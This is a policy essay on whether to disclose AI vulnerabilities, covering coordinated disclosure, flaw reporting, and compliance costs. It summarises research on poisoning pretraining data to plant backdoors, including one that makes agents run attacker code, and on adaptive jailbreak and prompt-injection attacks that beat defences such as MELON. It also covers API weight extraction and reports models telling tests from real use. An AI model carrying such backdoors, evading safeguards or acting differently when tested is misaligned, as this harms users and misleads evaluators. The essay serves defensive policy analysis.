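Publication probably helps less skilled attackers more, and expert attackers less, than it did in 2020. AI assistants can now explain a paper and write the code for it, so less skilled attackers can use published work. The same assistants help experts find flaws without relying on published research.

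### Three conditions and an illustration

Swire's model and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework point to three conditions that favour disclosure:

- attackers would probably find the flaw anyway;
- defenders can use the information;
- they can fix the flaw quickly wherever it exists.

A small calculation shows how these interact. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a system has N flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders fix a share d. If the two shares are independent, then

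expected exploitable flaws = N × a × (1 − d).

| Policy, with N = 20 | Share attackers find (a) | Share defenders fix (d) | Exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Disclosure, good repair | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Disclosure, poor repair | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Disclosure helps attackers equally in the last two rows, which differ only in the share of flaws that defenders fix. Yet it improves security in one row and more than doubles the danger in the other. With this much help to attackers, disclosure is safer than secrecy only if defenders fix more than 72% of the flaws.

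The result also depends on how well secrecy works. If better tools let attackers find 40% of the hidden flaws instead of 20%, secrecy would leave 5.6 exploitable flaws, and disclosure would need a repair rate of only 44% to do better. Progress in AI may therefore strengthen the case for disclosing flaws that defenders can repair.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Defenders often hurry to fix the flaws that attackers are already using, which would lower the totals, but the flaws that are hardest to repair may be the ones attackers prefer, which would raise them. In the good-repair case, four flaws remain open, and attackers might know about all of them or none. The formula also counts a flaw that stays open for a weekend the same as one open for years.

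### Telling the maker first

Security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a set delay. This gives the maker time to write a fix and a reason to do it quickly.

Some evidence suggests that publication speeds up repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. These effects are hard to isolate. When Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve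 vendor response?* (2016) plotted the data, from 2001 to 2003, publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer. The blog's likely explanation is that people report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first, but its attempt to adjust for this fitted the data poorly.

Attackers also respond to publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared security flaws that researchers published in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the potential targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger in periods with many new reports of flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

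That last finding is worrying now, because AI tools are producing many more reports. In 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, began giving makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. In a 2025 trial, described by Willis (2025), it also began announcing within about a week that it had found a flaw in a named product, without giving the details. The team replaced the 90-day policy in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. A patch also discloses the flaw it fixes, because attackers can use AI to compare it with the old code and work out the flaw almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another 30 days protects hardly anyone.

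Other companies are making similar changes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan in which the affected software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### A reporting system for AI flaws

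In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, proposed a similar system for flaws in AI models, with standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared centres that pass on reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre might work. Meta could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to every report about cybersecurity.

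Passing reports on to other developers matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Bommasani and colleagues note that company terms can expose independent testers to bans or lawsuits, which is why legal protection also matters. In 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research.

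Existing channels for reporting AI flaws are patchy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no such channel. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

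FLARE-AI, a tool built by Longpre and colleagues, lets a researcher fill in one form, with only six required fields, and send it to several developers, agencies and databases. The tool does not store reports centrally by default, because attackers would have an obvious reason to steal a collection of unfixed flaws. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

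### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Coordinated disclosure delays publication so that the maker can repair the flaw, but with AI the repair is often only partial. A programmer can replace a faulty line of code, whereas a trained model's weakness is spread across its weights, and new training may block some versions of an attack while others still work. Developers may not even be able to tell whether a flaw is gone, because the same request may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

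How far a repair spreads is a separate matter, and here some AI systems do better than ordinary software.

| System | Can the maker remove the weakness? | Does the repair reach every copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Usually | Only once users install the update |
| AI model behind an API | Often only in part | Yes, at once |
| AI model with published weights | Often only in part | No, old copies remain in use |

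A company that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter for every customer within minutes. Attackers can probe the new filter, but the company doesn't have to send out a patch for them to study. A developer that has published its weights can release a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch, and an attacker will keep the old one. Published weights are therefore likely to resemble the illustration's poor-repair case, while a model behind an API could resemble either case.

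Researchers may still have good reason to disclose flaws in open-weight models, because businesses that build on these models are defenders too. They can add their own filters or limit what the model can do, but only if they know about the weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends this kind of layered protection. It also suggests that unrepairable flaws may need coordination among more parties and longer delays before publication. Software companies, meanwhile, are shortening their deadlines. Both approaches can be sensible. A long delay does little good if attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves within weeks, but hundreds of businesses may need more than 30 days to add their own safeguards.

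Tiered disclosure can also help. Bommasani and colleagues would let developers describe general risks publicly, especially those already known from other models, and report specific vulnerabilities first to the people who can act on them. A developer might disclose publicly that long conversations can weaken its model's safeguards, but share the exact wording that does so only with other developers and testers. Customers would then know to be careful, while an attacker would still have to find wording that works.

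## Which weaknesses in AI systems can disclosure expose?

Corrupting a model's training data, getting past its filters and copying its weights each require different information. Researchers have tried all three in controlled experiments, so we can compare what they needed to know with what the law requires developers to publish. Published test questions can also make a model look better than it is, even if no one attacks it.

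### Training data sources

Data poisoning means planting material in a training dataset so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Attackers commonly use it to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

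*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply tamper with real datasets. Many image datasets are so large that their makers publish only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains have expired, so anyone can buy them and replace the images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a simulation on local copies, 1,000 altered images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Wikipedia had a similar weakness. It copied its articles for download in a predictable order, so a vandal could edit an article just before it was copied, and the copy would keep the edit even after volunteers corrected the live page.

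These attacks relied on specific public information, either a complete list of addresses or a timetable accurate to the minute. Yet the remedy for the image datasets was to publish more information, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, so that users can check that they have downloaded the original. Six of the datasets adopted such checks. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired domains for such an attack and found none.

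Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training data 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, whereas 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would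 have been 260 million.

An attacker may not need to know where a developer gets its data, either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who posts comments all over the web without knowing which pages a developer will collect. The researchers inserted text into copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, rather than posting on real sites. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build an open training dataset. A comment has to get past three obstacles.

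| What has to happen | Estimated chance | Could the attacker improve the odds? |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | Yes, by looking at the page |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | Only a little, since most comments survive |
| The page passes the developer's filters | 5.5% | Perhaps, with knowledge of the filters |

Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The last column, which is not part of the study, suggests where disclosure could matter. Naming Common Crawl as a source changes none of the three numbers, but publishing the exact filter rules might, because filtering removes about 95% of the pages that reach that stage.

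The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Graf and colleagues also tested how comment-style text affects a model. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's chosen brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training on clean data, the difference was less than three points.

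Backdoors can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of three models, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its data or the training method. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a customer comparing scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

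In this experiment, though, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. At the inclusion rate for comments, an attacker would have to try nearly two million pages to plant 2,500 documents, and more than 300 million to plant 500,000. So a nuisance backdoor looks easy to plant, but a reliable and dangerous one still looks difficult, at least by this route. However, the largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters, and the attack was stronger on larger models.

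Legally required disclosures would add little to what this attacker already assumes. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic, which list general categories, such as publicly available information, but name no specific datasets.

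The EU's rules go further. The European Commission requires developers to name their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and to give the period of collection. Developers must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A poisoner could search that list for a large forum with weak moderation. Crawler names might also help a poisoner who owns a site, since a site can show crawlers different content from what human visitors see, but owners need those names to block crawlers. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* does not require details of a developer's filtering, which would be the most likely to help a poisoner with the third obstacle.

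Timing also limits the damage. The summary is due when the model goes on the market, which is too late for an attacker to poison that model's original training data. The list could still help an attacker poison the next model if the developer returns to the same sites. Experience with these summaries is limited. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which is undated, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and the EU's AI Office could not penalise missing ones until August 2026.

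Developers who release their whole dataset and the tools that built it give attackers much more material to use. Graf and colleagues point out this risk but leave open how large it is. The same openness made their study possible and lets anyone search the data for poisoned examples.

### Safeguard design

Souly and colleagues defend publishing their results partly by arguing that a poisoner has to act first. The developer can then inspect the data and the finished model, so a warning helps the defender more. With safeguards such as filters, the developer acts first, and an attacker can study the filter before deciding what to send.

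Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it acts against its own user. The original tests of these defences mostly used static attacks, which are fixed lists of tricks that had worked before, and most reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated methods repeatedly tried an attack, measured how well it worked and revised it. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

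| Defence | How it works | Success of static attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Critics of disclosure can reasonably take these numbers as a warning about publishing how a safeguard works. But the table doesn't show how much that knowledge helps attackers, because an adapted attack also benefits from more computing power and from feedback after each attempt. Results for a defence called MELON give a better indication. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the instructions probably came from something it read. An automated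 search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about it, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code.

The share of attacks that MELON stopped therefore fell from 24% to 5%. How much this matters depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who can keep trying loses little by failing one time in four. But if a company closes the attacker's account after the first blocked attempt, and the attacker needs five successes in a row, keeping the design secret helps considerably. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of success is 0.76<sup>5</sup>, or about 25%, without knowledge of the defence, and 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%, with it.

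The same experiment supports the case for openness. A search given no information about MELON still beat it three times out of four, and a company that kept such a defence secret and ran only static tests would not have known about this weakness. The search also beat Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google whose design is proprietary, more than 90% of the time, using the filter's verdicts and confidence scores as a guide. Withholding that feedback might protect a filter better than hiding its description.

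Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human testers the details of every defence in a system. On a selected set of cases, their human competitors together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%, so automated testing alone would have missed some weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues propose confidential access for testers, which would allow this kind of human testing.

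The study is an imperfect guide to commercial chatbots. Many of the defences came from academic papers, and the researchers deliberately allowed themselves a lot of computing power. They also tested each defence largely on its own, whereas a company can add account monitoring and suspensions. Filters also stop many casual attackers, even if they fail against a determined expert.

A legally required summary would probably contain much less than the paper and code that helped against MELON. California's separate law on frontier models asks the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and it allows redactions for security. Such a summary might mention that a classifier screens requests, which an attacker could guess after a few refusals. The risk would rise if the summary explained what the classifier examines or when it runs, because even a few sentences about that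 could suggest a way around the classifier.

### Model interfaces and internals

The answers that a commercial model gives through an API contain some information about its weights. Model extraction is the attempt to recover those weights, or other hidden facts about a model, by sending it requests. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the first attack to obtain precise information of this kind from commercial language models.

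Their method depends on the shape of a model's last layer. Before choosing the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. The last layer, a table of weights called W, turns that list into a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × (list of h numbers).

The model's width, h, is much smaller than l. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. Every set of 32,000 scores is therefore a combination of the same 4,096 patterns. Once a researcher has collected 4,096 sufficiently varied sets, they can calculate any further set from those, so they can find h by counting how many sets they need before this becomes possible. They can also recover W from the same data, except for a mathematical transformation that they cannot determine from the outputs.

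Companies did not give customers the model's full scores for every possible next token, but Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct them with two API features. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make specific tokens more or less likely. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the width but asked the researchers not to publish it, and they did not extract the layer.

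W is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA example, it has 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, weights, roughly 2% of the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is about 0.4%. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The result mattered mostly because many people had assumed that outsiders could not recover any exact weights.

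The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, as one option, preventing customers from using the two features in the same request, because combining them made the attack about ten times cheaper. Another team independently found the same flaw around the same time, so staying silent would probably not have kept it hidden for long, as Hall and colleagues would expect.

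*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a later theoretical paper on extraction, studies whether an efficient method could reconstruct certain simplified language models from their answers alone. These include hidden Markov models, a much older kind of statistical model. Frontier models are far more complicated, so the paper is not evidence that anyone could copy one exactly. A rival can imitate a model more loosely by training on its answers, but that is mainly a commercial problem.

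Knowing a model's internals may also help less with jailbreaks than expected. Against a defence called RPO, Nasr and colleagues had 98% success with a method that worked directly on the text, and 96% with one that used calculations from inside the model. They describe attacks that use such calculations as still unreliable. This is only one comparison, and someone with the weights has other options, such as retraining the model to remove its refusals.

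Required disclosures, such as the 20 or so words on architecture in the EU's documentation form, are far less detailed than this. Even if a developer published the width, an attacker would gain little, because the extraction worked without knowing it in advance. The attack needed many precise outputs, which came from features that OpenAI and Google openly offered their customers, so a company worried about extraction should first look at what its API returns.

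### Test content

Once someone publishes a test, researchers quote its questions in papers, programmers copy them into public code collections, and people discuss the answers on forums. If a developer's crawler collects those pages, the developer may train its next model on the same questions that evaluators will use to test it. This is called contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. Developers can search their training data for exact copies, but translations and rewritten versions are harder to find.

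A simple example shows the effect on a score. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question. If 30% of the test questions were in its training data, and it remembers all of those answers, it will score

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%.

A model that scores 72% on a test because some of the questions leaked into its training data might score about 60% on new questions of equal difficulty, and the 12-point gap would reveal the leak. Smaller leaks are harder to detect because, with 200 questions in each set, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

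The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. If the questions concern dangerous skills, contamination makes the model look more capable than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If they test whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination makes it look safer than it is, which is worse. The static attacks described earlier cause a similar problem. Some developers trained their defences on known attacks and then tested them on similar ones, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

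Evaluators usually protect a test by keeping some questions private. They can publish the method and a few examples, and replace the questions from time to time. Hu and colleagues used held-back material to test what their poisoned models had learned. After the first stage of post-training, the backdoor in the largest model worked on 92.2% of prompts with triggers from the poisoned documents and 92.0% of prompts with related triggers the model had never seen. The model had evidently learned the general pattern and not just the examples. In an ordinary test, a similarly small gap between scores on old and new questions would be reassuring.

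Private tests have their own weaknesses. An evaluator who sends the questions through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, so the evaluator needs either a promise that the company will not keep them or a copy of the model to run elsewhere. Outsiders also can't check whether secret questions are any good. Publishing old questions would let others judge the quality of the test, but evaluators would first have to write replacements. This would not suit every subject, since the answers to a test about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous.

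Models may also learn from published descriptions of safety tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

The law covers test data, at least in California. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* counts testing and validating a system as part of training it, so the required summary should cover test and validation datasets too. But a high-level summary need not include any test questions. A developer can name the subjects it tested and report the scores without contaminating the tests.

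### How specific the information must be

The four kinds of information differ in how much detail an attacker needs to use them. The table starts with the kind that requires the least.

| Kind of information | Too general to help much | Specific enough to help |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard design | "We screen requests with a classifier" | A few sentences on how the check works |
| Training data sources | "Web crawl data", or the names of large sites | Page addresses, exact collection times or filter rules |
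| Test content | Subjects, methods and scores | The questions and answers |
| Model internals | The architecture or width | The weights, or a very large number of precise outputs |

The order of the middle two entries in the table is debatable. Someone who wants to inflate a model's score can prepare it for a type of question without having the exact wording, and a detailed list of web pages doesn't help an attacker who wants to poison the training data but cannot alter those pages. An attack that ranks low in the table can still do considerable harm. Most attackers would gain more from stolen weights than from a description of a filter, but no published summary would contain the weights.

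Developers therefore need to draft safeguard descriptions most carefully, while they can name a dataset or state a model's width with much less concern. The evidence for this ranking is still thin, because it comes mainly from the MELON comparison, which measured attack success with and without knowledge of the design for only one defence.

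## Does mandatory openness slow AI progress?

The other main objection to disclosure is that it slows progress. Writing reports and running tests takes staff time and can delay a release. A company also has less reason to pay for work that its rivals can copy. But disclosure can also speed progress, because everyone can build on a published method. If a leading developer has to publish a training method, it may invest less in finding the next one, which would slow progress at the frontier while the rest of the field catches up faster.

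Whether mandatory openness slows progress also depends on what the law makes public. The Californian and European laws require transparency but do not force anyone to release weights or code. Any reporting duty takes staff time, but copying is a problem only if the disclosed facts are useful to a rival.

### Staff time and delayed releases

People debating the EU's AI Act often cite two large estimates of compliance costs, both of which appear in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026). Compliance could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost by one estimate, and could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system by the other. Both estimates cover AI systems in general, most of which cost far less than a frontier model. A €400,000 bill would be about 6% of the $7–8 million that Writer spent on Palmyra X5, but less than 0.2% of the cost of a $300 million model.

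The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to prefer low numbers. But it based the estimate on the most demanding version of the rules then under discussion and described its assumptions as very conservative. The estimate predates the final Act and the code of practice, so it is only a rough guide to what companies pay now.

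California's SB 53 should cost a frontier developer less than a law that required new tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official bill analysis, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The bill sets no standards for how companies assess risk and requires them only to explain whether and how they do it. A company that already publishes a system card can put the required information there. Legislators also removed one of the more expensive duties, independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the full requirements from $100 million to $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

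Suppose, as a generous estimate, that complying with the law takes 25 full-time staff, each costing the company $1 million a year. The $25 million total would be 5% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.25% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The staffing figure is invented, but any cost that does not grow with the company will take the largest share of revenue from the smallest company covered. The same cost could recur if every state wrote its own law and required its own report. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call harmonisation between states "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers".

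Money may not be the main constraint, however. A frontier company can afford more lawyers, but it can't quickly hire more people who understand its newest model. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and needs three extra weeks to finish each report. If other staff keep training the next model, customers get every model three weeks late, but the delay doesn't accumulate. If the same researchers must stop to write the reports, they lose twelve weeks a year, nearly a quarter of their time. A rule that lets the company report separately from a release, as California's does for internal use, avoids the late releases but not the lost research time.

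Running the tests for a disclosure can take longer than writing it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of AI research and programming skill, are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. They don't expect this to be too burdensome, since developers already report such scores when they release a model. But they note that the most capable models may be close to the maximum score on these tests. A rule that names particular tests could therefore make companies keep paying for results that are no longer very informative. California avoids this by letting developers choose the tests.

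These costs look small next to the cost of a frontier model, at least for rules like California's. But the figures are forecasts and illustrations, and do not measure whether any law has delayed a model.

### Bostrom's argument about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the other two mechanisms. He usually uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as is practical, which is far more than current laws require.

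Bostrom's first premise is that one company can use an algorithm without leaving less of it for others. Publishing existing work therefore spreads it at very little cost. He expected this short-run effect to be positive but small, because so much AI research was already public. Leading developers now keep many more of their methods secret, so forcing them to publish would do more today both to help followers and to take away the leaders' advantage.

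Over a longer period, companies have to decide whether to pay for new research. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that temporary monopolies make existing products more expensive but give companies a reason to invent new ones. If rivals can use an idea immediately, its inventor may not recover the cost. Bostrom lists several reasons why companies would still do some research:

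- copying takes time and effort, so the inventor keeps a short lead;
- an idea can raise the value of something else the company sells, such as technical support for free software;
- doing research helps a company's staff understand and use other people's discoveries;
- talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations.

Openness also saves work that several companies would otherwise do separately.

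An invented example shows how these effects can pull apart. A new training method costs $100 million to develop and earns its inventor an extra $20 million for each month that rivals lack it:

profit = $20 million × months of lead − $100 million.

With a lead of 12 months, the inventor makes $140 million. If disclosure cuts the lead to eight months, the inventor still makes $60 million and will probably go ahead. At four months, the inventor loses $20 million and won't develop the method without another reason. Suppose ten rivals would each have spent $30 million rediscovering the method. Publication saves them a total of $300 million, but only if somebody develops the method.

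In this example, a rule that delays publication for at least five months lets the inventor recover its costs, and rivals still get the method eventually. Most required disclosures would shorten the inventor's lead much less than publishing the method would. Competitors might learn from a system card that a model has become better at mathematics without learning how.

Bostrom also distinguishes voluntary openness from mandatory openness. He thinks a company that chose to be open would probably speed progress, especially in basic theory and in better ways of making things, because its choice would leave other companies' incentives largely intact. But in one economic model he cites, a philanthropist who gives away inventions discourages so much commercial research that growth falls. When a law or a professional norm imposes openness on everyone, Bostrom calls the effect on speed "ambiguous".

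His next premise is that faster progress would be good in the short and medium term, because its economic benefits would probably outweigh harms such as lost jobs and military misuse. A slight slowdown from openness could still leave people better off, since they would get existing technology more cheaply, but the harm from a large slowdown would outweigh that benefit.

For the long run, Bostrom asks whether openness would help people keep very advanced AI under control, and whether those who control it would use it for the common good. He expects openness to have only a modest effect on when such AI arrives, and gives more weight to how close the competition is at that point. If a developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe, it can take them only if its rivals are more than six months behind. Shared algorithms would narrow that gap, although some people think sharing would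 also remove the motive to race. But openness also lets outsiders examine safety work. Bostrom thinks this may improve safety more than performance, because a developer can fool itself about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities.

He considers almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term, but thinks its long-term desirability depends on what a developer is open about.

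| Subject of openness | Possible long-run benefit | Possible long-run cost | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI | A leader has less room to pause | Probably bad near the arrival of very advanced AI, less so before |
| Data | Rivals start from a more equal position | Removes another source of a leader's advantage | No separate verdict |
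| Safety methods | Outsiders can find mistakes and contribute | Sensitive technical details may come out too | Good if those details stay private |
| Capabilities | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may hurry | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims | He identifies no major cost | Generally good |

The entries for data follow from his remark that when everyone has the same algorithms, companies differ mainly in their data and computing power.

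Disclosure laws deal mostly with the last three rows of the table, where Bostrom is more favourable. Critics who cite his warnings about open code against system cards are applying them to a different kind of disclosure. Part of his case for publishing code early has also weakened. He reasoned that if very advanced AI was still far off, anything published early would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. It was more plausible in 2017 than it is in 2026 that very advanced AI was far off.

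He also noticed a problem with being open at first and closing later. A company that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied what happens to innovation when a government makes companies reveal more, or forbids them to reveal anything. Some of the evidence comes from EU law, which requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements. Countries can exempt smaller private firms from much of this requirement, and they set the size limit differently. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke used these differences in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019) to compare industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. Because a firm's size may depend on how innovative it is, they applied each country's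 limits to one standard European distribution of firm sizes and calculated what share of each industry would have to report.

When 10% more of an industry's firms had to report, the share of firms that innovated was about 5% lower, for example 38 in every 100 instead of 40. The average firm spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall because a few firms, probably large ones, spent more. Smaller firms in niche markets seem to have lost the most, because larger competitors could see from their accounts which markets were profitable.

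Germany, which did not enforce its reporting rules until 2007, provides a second test. Breuer and colleagues compared places where the change affected many firms with places where it affected few. The number of innovating firms fell here too, as did total innovation spending within local markets. Much of this decline came from markets with only one or two firms, where few others could learn from the disclosures. The companies' arguments about secrecy therefore had some basis. Reporting was associated with lower profit margins and fewer innovations that firms had developed themselves, though it did not reduce imitation. It also made finance easier to obtain, but not by enough to offset the loss.

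This result only partly applies to AI. European law always requires the largest firms to report, so the study mainly measures what happens when smaller firms must report too. California's law instead puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers. If disclosure moves innovation from the firms that reveal information to those that read it, California's rules should help smaller companies more than they hurt them. A future law with a much lower threshold could recreate the European problem, particularly for a small developer with one profitable speciality.

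Patents disclose technical information, which is closer to an algorithmic secret than financial accounts are. Before 2000, an American patent application usually stayed secret until the government granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act then required publication after 18 months. Opponents included 26 Nobel laureates, who warned the Senate that the change would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

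Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) tested that prediction in *Patent Publication and Innovation* by comparing 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with European applications for the same inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed only the American ones. Later inventors cited the American patents 14.7% more over ten years, and the first citations came 25–29% sooner. Closely related inventions overlapped less than before and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies were wasting less effort on the same problems.

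Investment did not fall either. Companies whose patents became public about 16 months sooner than those of otherwise similar companies increased their research spending by 4%. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu's published version (2023) reports the same 4% for companies listed on the stock market. The earlier version compares the increase to the effect of raising the American research tax credit from 20% to 26%. The third mechanism appears to have been at least as strong as the second.

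Other research on the same law is less favourable. Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found that companies innovated more when they could read other firms' patents, but less when their own patents revealed their business plans. Companies with the most to lose also rewrote their applications to hide useful signals. AI developers could likewise comply with a duty to describe their methods by writing descriptions that teach nobody anything. IESE (2026), a business school, reports a newer study in which some measures meant to help innovative companies had the opposite effect. So some companies probably lost out despite the net gain that Hegde and colleagues found.

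These findings are hard to apply to AI because a patent owner receives a temporary monopoly in exchange for revealing an invention. The 1999 law also allowed inventors to seek royalties for use between publication and the grant of the patent, and those who did not want foreign protection could opt out of early publication. An AI developer forced to publish an unpatented training method would have none of these protections, so its rivals could use the method. I would expect the effect on investment to be worse than in the patent study.

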